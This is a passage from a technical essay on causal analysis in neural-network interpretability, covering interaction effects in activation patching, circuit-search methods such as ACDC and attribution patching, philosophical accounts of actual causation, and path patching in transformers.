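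The cross-interaction also changes sign with the direction of the experiment. In the OR circuit, denoising A or B alone raises the output by 1, and denoising both also raises it by 1, which is 1 less than the sum of the single gains. In the AND circuit, the single gains are 0 and the joint gain is 1. For the output AB, INT is +1 and xINT is −1, because INT is A's effect with B clean minus its effect with B corrupted, and xINT subtracts in the opposite order.

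Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the embedding of "Peace" is enough without the other.

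However, a negative xINT under noising does not prove that there is an AND gate. In a chain where B copies A and the output copies B, noising A, noising B, and noising both each lower the output by 1, exactly as for AB. In the chain, the second patch adds nothing because the value inserted at B already cuts A off from the output. Denoising distinguishes the two cases, since restoring either component of the chain restores the output, while restoring only one input of an AND gate does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda also use "AND" for serial dependence, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so the label alone doesn't show which structure they mean.

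Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the sign of xINT to check a 2023 account of the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. The 2023 study described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. If the MLPs formed only a chain, every pair should have a negative xINT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose year ends in 01, and measured how far the logits of valid year endings exceeded those of invalid ones. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, the results fit a chain for MLP 0 paired with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, and for MLP 1 paired with MLP 3.

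MLP 2 was the exception. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLPs 2 and 3 also had a positive xINT, of 0.134. MLP 2 seems to overlap in function with its neighbours, and scoring the MLPs one at a time understates their combined effect. The signs were the same when the inserted values came from each prompt's own corrupted run. This is good evidence of overlap, though only for one task in one small model.

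Larger groups can also interact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a network continue a sequence it has seen before, in several models. It compares ablating the five heads whose attention looks most like induction, ablating the rest of the larger "community" of heads they belong to, and ablating the whole community. Ablating the five heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the networks' gain from repetition, with the lowest figure in GPT-2 large. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating them and of ablating the rest of the community added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

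This is a negative cross-interaction between two groups. It could mean that the groups depend on each other, but it may also result from the measure, because a network can't lose much more than all of its gain. In Pythia-2.8B, for instance, ablating the community's 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain. If ablating either of two groups alone destroys more than half of the gain, ablating both cannot destroy as much as the sum of the two separate losses.

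### Order and credit

Experimenters often apply patches in sequence and record the change at each step. If every inserted value is fixed beforehand and each patch targets a different component, the order doesn't affect the final output, because the last run has the same components holding the same values either way. The change recorded at each step does depend on the order. With max(A, B), patching A and then B gives losses of 0 and 1, so B appears responsible for the whole loss. Patching B first makes A appear responsible. With AB, whichever component the experimenter patches first appears responsible.

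*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) follows a typical sequence from single to combined interventions. It ranks attention heads by their causal mediation scores from single patches, then ablates the top head, the top two, and so on through the whole model. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, whereas in a control condition it did so only after almost every head was ablated. The study concludes that the three types of head it identifies are sufficient and necessary for the task.

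The curve supports the claim that the network needs the highly ranked heads as a group, but it is weaker evidence about any single head. If two of them formed an OR pair, the output would drop only when the second was removed, although the network could do without either one alone. Removing a head might also have no further effect because a head it depends on has already been removed.

One way to remove the arbitrariness is to average each component's contribution over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. The decomposition into cross-interactions shows what this average does. In any order, xINT(T) enters the running total at the moment when the experimenter patches the last member of T. Over all orders, each member of T is equally often the last, so each receives an equal share:

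φ(M) = NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)/|T|,

where the sum runs over all subsets T that contain M and at least one other component. The shares add up to the joint loss, which makes them convenient for dividing up credit.

Each component's share is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 for max(A, B), 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for AB, and 1/2 for (A + B)/2, where the components do not interact. The Shapley values are identical in all three networks, but disabling the behaviour requires removing both components in the first network and only one in the second, while removing one in the third would halve the output. Predicting these outcomes requires the single effects and the cross-interactions, which the Shapley average combines into one number.

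### Stored and recomputed values

Order can affect even the final output if some of the inserted values come from a run that the experimenter has already patched. Take a network in which A copies the input, B copies A, and Y = A + B. On an input of 1, both components equal 1 and Y is 2. The experimenter patches A to 0 and then has a choice about B:

- If B recomputes, it also becomes 0 and Y falls to 0.
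- If the experimenter inserts B's stored value from the clean run, B stays at 1 and Y falls only to 1.
- If the experimenter inserts the value that B takes in the patched run, that value is 0, so Y is 0, just as if B had recomputed freely.

The loss of 2 includes A's influence through B, and the loss of 1 leaves it out. Suppose a protocol has two steps, "set A to 0" and "fix B at its current value". In that order, they give Y = 0. In the reverse order, B is still 1 when the experimenter fixes it, so Y = 1. The description of a sequence therefore has to specify which run each value came from.

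Published ablations differ in this way. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two methods of ablating attention heads. Full ablation sets a head's output to zero and recomputes everything after it. Pattern-preserving ablation records every head's attention weights in a run of the intact network, then reuses those weights in a second run with the chosen heads ablated. The ablation can still change what information later heads copy, but not how much they attend to each position.

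The two methods gave similar results in that study, which suggests that changes in later attention contributed little to the effects it measured. They would give different results on the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. An ablation that preserved attention patterns would block this influence and make the S-inhibition heads look much less important.

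### The cost of searching combinations

A set of n components has 2^n subsets. That is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about 2 × 10^43 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Running that many forward passes is impossible, so we can't measure every interaction even in this small model. Testing every pair is feasible, since 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. They form 487,344 triples.

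Measuring only pairwise interactions can mislead, though. Suppose three components each carry clean information, and the output is 1 if at least two of them do and 0 otherwise. Noising any one has no effect, and noising any two lowers the output by 1, so each pair has an xINT of +1. Adding the three pairwise terms predicts a joint loss of 3, but the true loss is 1 because the three-way term is −2.

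Researchers therefore rely on searches that visit only a small fraction of the subsets. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an influential search for the edges of a circuit. ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, replacing the information passing along each edge with the stored value from the corrupted run. If the network's predictions move away from the original ones by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge and tests the next one in the remaining network. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges at this level of detail, so the search needs roughly that many tests, whereas testing every pair of edges would take about 542 million. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

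Because ACDC tests each edge in a network that it has already pruned, it can detect some effects that single patches miss. Its results can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC cut the first head it tested and kept the second. Cutting the first head did not change the output, but it made the second necessary. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the missing head has no part in the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues also found one case in trained networks where the order affected the results. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, testing the heads of each layer in ascending order produced better circuits.

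Attribution patching is faster still. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output in the clean run:

estimated change = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · slope of the output with respect to that activation.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component, because the backward pass computes all the slopes at once. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position.

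The method estimates the effect of a set of components by adding their individual estimates, so it treats every interaction between them as zero. For the OR gate, written smoothly as Y = A + B − AB, the slope with respect to A in the clean run is 1 − B = 0. The estimate is zero for each input and for the pair. For the AND gate, both slopes are 1, so the estimated joint loss is 2 instead of 1.

Kramár and colleagues corrected two other errors. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, the slope is almost zero, although a large change in the input might redirect the head completely. They therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use slopes only after that step. A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel out, so that a small error in one makes an important component look negligible. To catch such cases, they repeat the estimate with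 the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero. In their improved method, AtP\*, they then check the highest-scoring components with exact patches. These changes bring the estimates closer to the true effect of a single patch, but that effect is zero for the inputs of an OR gate, so a better approximation cannot identify them.

Patching random sets of components can reveal roles that single patches miss. Kramár and colleagues also tested a method that patches many random sets, including each component with probability p, and compares the average effect of sets with and without a given component. They show that it estimates single effects without bias if there are no interactions, and otherwise with a small bias that grows with p under a simple model. If A and B feed an OR gate, patching A changes the output only when B is also patched, so the estimate for A is p. This is wrong as an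 estimate of A's single effect, which is zero, but it shows that A has a role. Averaging the estimate over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, the Shapley value.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose combining noising and denoising. They predict that, with noising, ACDC and methods that learn which edges to keep by gradual optimisation will find only some of the edges into an OR gate, while methods based on slopes will find none. With denoising, the same weaknesses apply to AND gates. They therefore run each search in both directions. They label an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising does, and an "ADDER", whose inputs contribute separately, if both do.

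In GPT-2 small, tests that removed one or two edges into the same component supported these labels. On the IOI task, removing a second AND edge did little further damage, removing one OR edge had hardly any effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the definition, since OR edges are by definition ones that the noising search did not find. Stronger evidence is that removing a combined circuit from the network damaged performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. Across 30 random seeds on IOI, with 1,000 edges per circuit, pairs of noising circuits from ACDC differed by 21.8 more edges on average than pairs of combined ones. For learned masks, the gap was 89.6 edges.

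The combined circuits were no more faithful than those found by noising, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate directly. But faithfulness is a poor test of that advantage, because a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to preserve the output.

Chen and colleagues had to assume that the two searches are comparable when they return equal numbers of edges. If one returns many more, ADDER edges get the wrong label. The three labels are also too coarse for some interactions. In a network such as Y = 2M + B + 3MB, each component has an effect in both directions, so it would count as an ADDER input even though half of the total effect requires M and B together. In the example where any two of three components suffice, patching one component has no effect in either direction. A search that tested only single patches would miss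 all three, and a greedy search would cut the first one it tried and keep the other two.

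## Redundant causes and causal chains

Philosophers studied redundant causes and misleading causal chains long before researchers looked for circuits in neural networks. Their test cases involve assassins, boulders and thrown rocks, but their definitions of causation address a question that also arises in every stacked experiment: when we test whether one event caused another, which other variables may we hold fixed, and at what values?

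The definitions concern particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims of actual causation, such as that one man's smoking caused his cancer last year. Patching a network on a single prompt gives evidence about actual causation because it concerns what produced the output on that prompt.

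### Where the simple test fails

David Lewis gave the counterfactual theory of causation its best-known form in 1973. When events C and E both occurred, E counterfactually depends on C if E would not have occurred without C. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Noising a single component of a network applies the same test by checking whether the output would have differed if that component had carried other information.

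Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. This is called overdetermination. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw individually. Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is called preemption. Testing for dependence fails here too, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Yet most people have no doubt that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not.

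Lewis therefore treated dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. He also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from one to the other. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) illustrates this with a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots, and the victim dies. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but it does depend on the bullet in flight, because by then the supervisor has already held her fire. The bullet in turn depends on the shot. No such chain connects Suzy's throw to the shattering of the bottle, because Billy's rock is already on its way and the shattering never depends on Suzy's. Lewis set simultaneous causes aside, saying that he had no clear intuitions about them, but a researcher who wants a complete list of the components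 behind a behaviour can't leave them out.

### What each account holds fixed

Hitchcock's own solution is to hold some variables fixed while changing the suspected cause. He represents a situation as a graph and defines a route as a sequence of arrows from cause to outcome. A route is active if changing the cause changes the outcome while all variables between them on other routes keep their actual values. The supervisor did not in fact shoot. If we hold that fixed and suppose the trainee had not shot either, the victim survives, so the trainee's shot is a cause.

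This does not work for two simultaneous causes, because Billy's actual throw is enough to shatter the bottle by itself. For such cases, Hitchcock defines a weakly active route. Variables off the route may take values they did not actually have, as long as those values do not change the outcome or the later variables on the route. He calls the permitted values the redundancy range. When Suzy throws, the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws, so "Billy does not throw" is within the range. If he does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy.

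James Woodward takes a similar approach in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds fixed the outcome's direct causes that are not on the route being tested. In his basic definition they keep their actual values, while in his extended one they may take any values within the redundancy range. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) list his account among those closely related to Halpern and Pearl's definition.

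Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, divide the variables into two groups. One contains the suspected cause, the outcome and the process that connects them, and the other contains everything else. The suspected cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and there must be some setting of the second group, actual or not, that meets two conditions:

- With the second group at that setting, changing the suspected cause removes the outcome.
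- With the suspected cause at its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any or all of the second group take that setting, even if one also returns any of the first group to their actual values.

A separate minimality requirement removes irrelevant details, so that dropping a match while sneezing doesn't count as the cause of a fire.

The first condition alone would make Billy's throw a cause in the preemption case, because the shattering depends on it if Suzy does not throw. The second condition excludes it because Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. The model therefore needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, since Suzy and Billy have identical roles in a model with only the two throws and the bottle. Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause always depends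 on the model.

In his 2015 paper, Halpern allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, which makes the second condition unnecessary. He also lets several variables together count as a cause. When two rocks hit at once, neither throw is a cause by itself, but the pair is, and each throw is part of it. He supports the stricter definition partly with the example of an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate joins the ballot and receives no votes, the 2005 definition makes the two people who voted against the winner causes of the victory. This is because, if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the newcomer, one more switch from the losing side would have produced a tie. A language model also chooses among many candidates, so under the 2005 definition a head that favoured a wrong token could similarly count as a cause of the right answer.

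None of these definitions has settled the matter. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that the second condition of the 2005 definition is supported only by its success with examples, not by an argument that it captures what it means for a cause to be sufficient. Halpern himself writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one.

### Two heads, tested each way

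Suppose attention heads A and B can each write the right answer, and the output is Y = max(A, B). The input x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and A = x. In one network, B = x, so both heads write the answer in the clean run. In the other, B = x(1 − A), so B writes the answer only when x = 1 and A has not written it.

| Experiment | Y if both write at once | Y if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
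| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, A noised, B recomputes | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, A noised, B held at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, B noised | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, both noised | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A denoised | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, B denoised | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary noising gives the same results for both networks, whether the experimenter patches the heads one at a time or together. The cross-interaction is +1 in each, so it can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Holding B at its clean value distinguishes them, as does denoising B. The experimenter could also read B's activation in the clean run, which is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

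If the clean run is the event to explain, a variable's actual value is its clean activation. The definitions then imply the following about which heads caused the output.

| Test | Other variables that may be fixed | Values allowed | Both write at once | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | None | None | Neither | Neither |
| Active route | Those between cause and outcome on other routes | Actual | Neither | A |
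| Weakly active route | Any off the route | Any within the redundancy range | A and B | A |
| Definition of 2005 | Any outside the connecting process | Any that meet the second condition | A and B | A |
| Modified definition of 2015 | Any | Actual | The pair, with each head a part | A |

Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that the search for a single correct definition is a mistake, because each test gives different information about how to prevent an outcome. If the outcome depends directly on a cause, removing that cause is enough. If there is a backup, one must also stop it from taking over. If there are simultaneous causes, one must remove each of them separately. This approach suits circuit research well, since a claim that a head "causes" a behaviour is of little use for disabling the behaviour unless it specifies what else must be patched.

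### Dependence along a chain

Lewis's use of chains made causation transitive by definition, so that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. In a well-known counterexample from Ned Hall, a boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and the boulder passes overhead. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and would not have survived without ducking. Yet it would be odd to say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

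Hitchcock writes the case as equations. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if the hiker survives, with D = F and S = max(1 − F, D). With F held at 1, changing D from 1 to 0 changes S from 1 to 0. But changing F from 1 to 0 also changes D to 0 and leaves S at 1, because the boulder both creates the danger and prompts the action that averts it.

Neither route from F to S is active. If we hold D at 1, the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls, so the direct route is inactive. The route through D is inactive too, because the direct route has no intermediate variable to hold fixed, and S doesn't change when F does. Hitchcock admits that one could add a variable to the direct route for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. Holding that variable at its actual value would make the route through D active, and the boulder would count as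 a cause. He leaves it out because including it would require taking seriously the possibility that a boulder appears in front of the hiker's head without having fallen. Patching experiments routinely create that sort of state, so whether a network component counts as a cause may depend on how finely the experimenter divides the network.

The arithmetic is even simpler in a network where B copies A and the output subtracts A from B:

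B = A, Y = B − A.

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A set to 0, B recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A set to 0, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching A changes B, and patching B changes Y. But patching A to any value leaves Y at 0, because A's effect through B exactly cancels its direct effect. The last row shows the direct effect alone, with B held fixed. A researcher who tested each link separately and drew A → B → Y would wrongly conclude that patching A changes Y, even though both arrows are correct.

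Chains can also fail without any cancellation. Michael McDermott imagined a right-handed terrorist who intends to press a detonator. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite changed how he pressed the detonator, and the explosion depended on his pressing it, but the bomb would have exploded without the bite. The only route from the bite to the explosion transmits no effect, because the bite affects which hand he uses, while the explosion depends only on whether he presses.

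### When dependence carries over

In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern works out when such inferences are safe. Suppose that in a given run B depends on A, and Y depends on B. Let b′ be the value B takes when A is set to a′. Halpern proves that Y depends on A if and only if, for some a′, setting A to a′ and B to b′ together changes Y.

In a network, patching A already sets B to b′, so patching B as well is redundant, and checking the condition only requires patching A and looking at Y. The condition is therefore more useful for understanding why a chain holds than for avoiding an experiment. In billiards, for example, if the player takes no shot, the first ball stays still, and each later ball stays still because the one before it does. The last ball's movement therefore depends on the shot.

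Halpern's other result does allow an inference from the links to the chain. It requires two conditions:

- For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
- B lies on every causal path from A to Y.

The proof starts from Y's dependence on B, which means that some value b′ of B would change Y. By the first condition, some value a′ of A produces b′. By the second, A can influence Y only through B, so setting A to a′ changes Y just as setting B to b′ does.

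The second condition, that every path from A to Y passes through B, is not sufficient on its own. The terrorist's button press lies on the only path from the bite to the explosion, but the button is pressed whether or not the bite happens, so the first condition fails. In the example B = A, Y = B − A, A can give B any value, but the second condition fails because A also affects Y directly. Halpern adds that the two conditions are not necessary, because influences along several paths often do not cancel.

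### Chains in neural networks

Because of these results, Mueller assumes by default that dependence in networks does not carry over along chains. He considers it unlikely that A alone could determine B's value, since so many other components feed into B. Bottlenecks are also rare, because a neuron's influence can pass through any of the neurons in the next layer, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and Y.

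His argument supports caution better than it supports the claim that chains usually fail. Halpern's necessary condition concerns only what happens to B and Y when A changes, given the input and the rest of the network, so A need not determine B by itself. Without a bottleneck, influences along different paths could cancel but need not, so the evidence for the links does not settle whether the chain holds.

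Causal chains may not be transitive even if B is the entire residual vector after a layer, although Mueller suggests they would be. Suppose that head A writes in a direction that all later layers ignore. Patching A changes the residual stream, and some changes to the stream alter the output, but patching A does not. This has the same structure as the dog bite example, since A can produce only some of the values that the stream might take.

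A search that keeps only components that affect the output can miss part of a mechanism, as a case study in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, shows. In 2024 Marks and colleagues had studied how this model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Using features extracted with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent activations as combinations of a few active features, they found one mechanism that copies earlier list elements and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second seemed to begin at an attention feature in layer 3 with no incoming edges, so their circuit did not explain how the model computes the next item from the input.

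Mueller repeated their search but measured the activation of that layer-3 feature instead of the difference between two output logits. This revealed two chains leading to the feature:

| Layer | Number chain | Comma chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences | Commas and items in comma-separated number lists |

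The new circuit also suggests that the feature responds mainly to numerical succession, which would make "general succession" too broad a label. However, the search also picked up features of doubtful value, including one for numbers inside a particular citation format that was common in the dataset. Mueller calls the study an anecdote, and it concerns one hand-labelled feature in a model that was small even in 2024. The study also does not show that the earlier features have no effect on the output, since a search can drop a component whose effect is below its threshold.

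He advises reading each edge in a circuit as a local claim about the two components it joins, and testing components further apart before drawing any conclusion about them. Researchers who want to predict how a model will generalise should keep some components that influence only other components, whereas those who want to edit or prune a model may need only the ones that affect the output. More varied datasets would help filter out features that matter for only a few inputs.

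### Finding redundant components

To detect redundant causes, Mueller recommends using both negative and positive counterfactuals: ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. A component counts as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. For minimal pairs of prompts, this resembles Heimersheim and Nanda's suggestion to combine noising with denoising.

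The two-head example shows why an injected value sometimes has to come from a run other than the clean one. When B is a backup, its clean value is 0, so denoising B has no effect. Injecting a 1 produces the answer, but B takes that value only when A is ablated. The result therefore supports a weaker claim, that B can produce the answer, although it did not do so in the clean run.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the acting cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only in part. If it compensates fully, as in the two-head example, ablating A does not change the output, so simple ablation misses both causes.

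He considers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable when the search space is so large. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions would systematically hide certain features. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence about which kinds those might be.

Another objection is that overdetermination and preemption concern events that either happen or do not, whereas components in a network can have effects of any size. Mueller answers that the same problems return as questions of size. If A strongly affects B and B strongly affects Y, A may still have very little effect on Y. Researchers also usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, which turns continuous effects into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a logistic function, so that Y = 1/(1 + e^−(6A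 + 6B − 3)), and both equal 1. Setting one of them to 0 lowers Y by about 0.05, while setting both to 0 lowers it by about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.1, a search that tests one component at a time would exclude both.

Mueller does not think these problems require another theory of causation, since many of the alternatives address the difficulty of observing counterfactuals, which does not arise in networks. He suggests searching greedily over sets of components, and testing search methods on toy models built to contain overdetermination, preemption and broken chains.

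He concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Researchers had observed preemption, in the form of backup heads, and had found that networks contain a lot of redundant information. But when several components promote the same output, their contributions often add up, and each then has a measurable effect of its own.

Two later results in GPT-2 small come closer to showing redundant causes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MLPs 1 and 2 on the Greater-Than task, and each had a clear effect alone, so the two overlap only in part. The edges that Chen and colleagues labelled as OR inputs are better candidates, but the label would also fit head A when head B is its backup, since denoising detects A and noising does not.

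To establish overdetermination, an experimenter would need to show that both components carry the information in the clean run, that neither changes its output when the other is noised, and that the behaviour fails only when both are noised. Two heads in the same layer would be good candidates because neither receives the other's output, so neither can act as the other's backup. A later component might still compensate for the loss of one head.

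## Effects along a chosen path

Arrows in a circuit diagram represent connections between components. In the IOI circuit, separate evidence for two successive arrows did not establish whether influence passes along both in sequence. Patching a component can't show this either, because it changes what the component sends to every later component at once. To test a single path, the experimenter has to intervene on the connections.

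### Switching connections

Take a graph in which the input X affects W, W affects both M and the output Y, and M affects Y:

W = w(X), M = m(W), Y = y(W, M).

To measure the effect along X → W → M → Y, we can't hold W or M fixed, since both must vary for anything to pass along the path. For a similar graph, Pearl proposed fixing individual arguments of the equations instead of whole variables. M receives W's new value, while Y's equation still contains W's baseline value. With a as the clean input and the corrupted input a′ as the baseline, the effect is

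y(W(a′), m(W(a))) − y(W(a′), m(W(a′))).

A path-specific effect is the change in the output when new information travels along a chosen set of connections while all other connections keep their baseline values. The baseline can also be the clean run, with corrupted information on the chosen path. The two versions can differ for the same reason that the PIE and the NIE do.

Pearl argued that some practical decisions amount to blocking one path by which an action has consequences. A firm that conceals a decision from a competitor blocks the effects that would have come through the competitor's reaction to it, without holding the competitor's behaviour fixed.

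### The recanting witness

Pearl left open the question of which path-specific effects can be learned from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered it in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* with a simple test on the graph. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia and both remedies affect survival directly, whereas headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

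Suppose we want to know how patients on AZT would fare if they took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia then has to take two values at once, its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and can keep their no-AZT value throughout.

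In the four-node graph, W is the recanting witness because its value must be W(a) at M for the target path but W(a′) at Y for the bypass. More generally, a variable other than the starting one is a recanting witness if a chosen path passes through it to the outcome and another path from it to the outcome is not chosen.

Avin and colleagues show why experiments fail by constructing two models that no experiment can distinguish. Each model can be read as a population with three equally common types of people. The table gives the value of W for each type without and with treatment.

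| Type | First population, untreated | First population, treated | Second population, untreated | Second population, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both populations, W is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. M copies W. Y is 1 if W or M is 1, and otherwise depends on a coin toss. Every trial gives the same results in both populations, even one that sets W and M directly.

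Suppose M receives the treated value of W, while Y receives the untreated value directly. In the first population, everyone has a 1 in at least one of the two conditions, so Y is always 1. In the second, people of type 3 have a 0 in both, so Y is 1 with probability 5/6. Without treatment, Y is 1 with probability 5/6 in both populations, so the path-specific effect is 1/6 in the first and zero in the second. Trials show how common each value of W is under each condition, but not which two values belong to the same person.

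Avin and colleagues prove that experiments on the variables in the graph cannot identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. Without one, experiments suffice as long as no hidden factor influences two of the variables. In linear models, the effect can be identified even with a recanting witness, because it is the product of the coefficients on the path's arrows, whatever values the witness takes.

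The problem can arise even for an ordinary indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes an exposure that affects a variable L, which in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. Separating all paths through the mediator from the rest makes L a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation without cross-world counterfactuals, so that future trials can test its claims. This theory remains closely tied to the older approach except when there is a recanting witness.

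Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that transformers are full of recanting witnesses, because the inputs to every component also reach later layers by a route that bypasses it. But the theorem of Avin and colleagues concerns what we can infer from ordinary experiments. In a network, the experimenter can also store W's output from two runs and send one copy to M and the other to Y. The experimenter can then measure the path-specific effect directly, although its value still depends on the baseline.

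### Path patching, step by step

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this operation into a general method. They begin by writing the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with skip connections, the network computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times on the right, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label yields

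G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To corrupt only the path through f₀ and then f₁, we set x₃ to the corrupted input and the other three to the clean one. Here f₀ is the recanting witness, because it sends its corrupted output to f₁ and its clean output to the final sum.

In practice, nobody needs to build the expanded network. To corrupt the path from component A through a later component B to the output, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

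1. Run the clean input and store every component's output and the residual stream.
2. Run the corrupted input and store A's output.
3. Take the clean residual stream as it enters B, subtract A's clean output and add A's corrupted output. Components between A and B keep their clean outputs.
4. Recompute B from this altered input.
5. Take the clean residual stream after the last layer, subtract B's clean output and add the recomputed one. Components after B also keep their clean outputs.
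6. Convert the result into logits and compare it with the clean run.

For a longer path, the experimenter repeats steps 3 and 4 at each component along it. A's corrupted output in step 2 reflects every route from the input to A, so to restrict those routes, the experimenter must start the path earlier in the network.

Path patching can also separate the inputs of a single attention head. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and this comparison determines the attention weights. A third vector, the value, carries the information that the head copies. Path patching can send corrupted information to the queries alone, for instance, to test whether an earlier component affects the head's queries or the information it copies.

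Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually test a set of paths rather than one. They keep clean information on all the paths that are important under a hypothesis, send the corrupted input along all the others, and measure how much the output changes. If it changes little, the important paths are sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs tested. They use the same corrupted input for all the unimportant paths, which saves computation. It also avoids a problem that arises when several components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them, because separate corrupted inputs would then produce a mixture that no single input would.

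### Direct and total effects of a component

The shortest path from a component to the output goes through the residual stream alone. To measure the effect along it, we put A's corrupted output into the stream after the last layer and leave everything else clean. Let r be the clean stream at that point, Δ the difference between A's clean and corrupted outputs, and L the output metric as a function of the stream. Then

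direct effect = L(r) − L(r − Δ).

For the total effect of A, we corrupt it at its own layer and let all later components recompute. If r_A is the final stream that results, then

total effect = L(r) − L(r_A).

This is the component's NIE. It covers every path that leaves A, including paths on which later components counteract the change.

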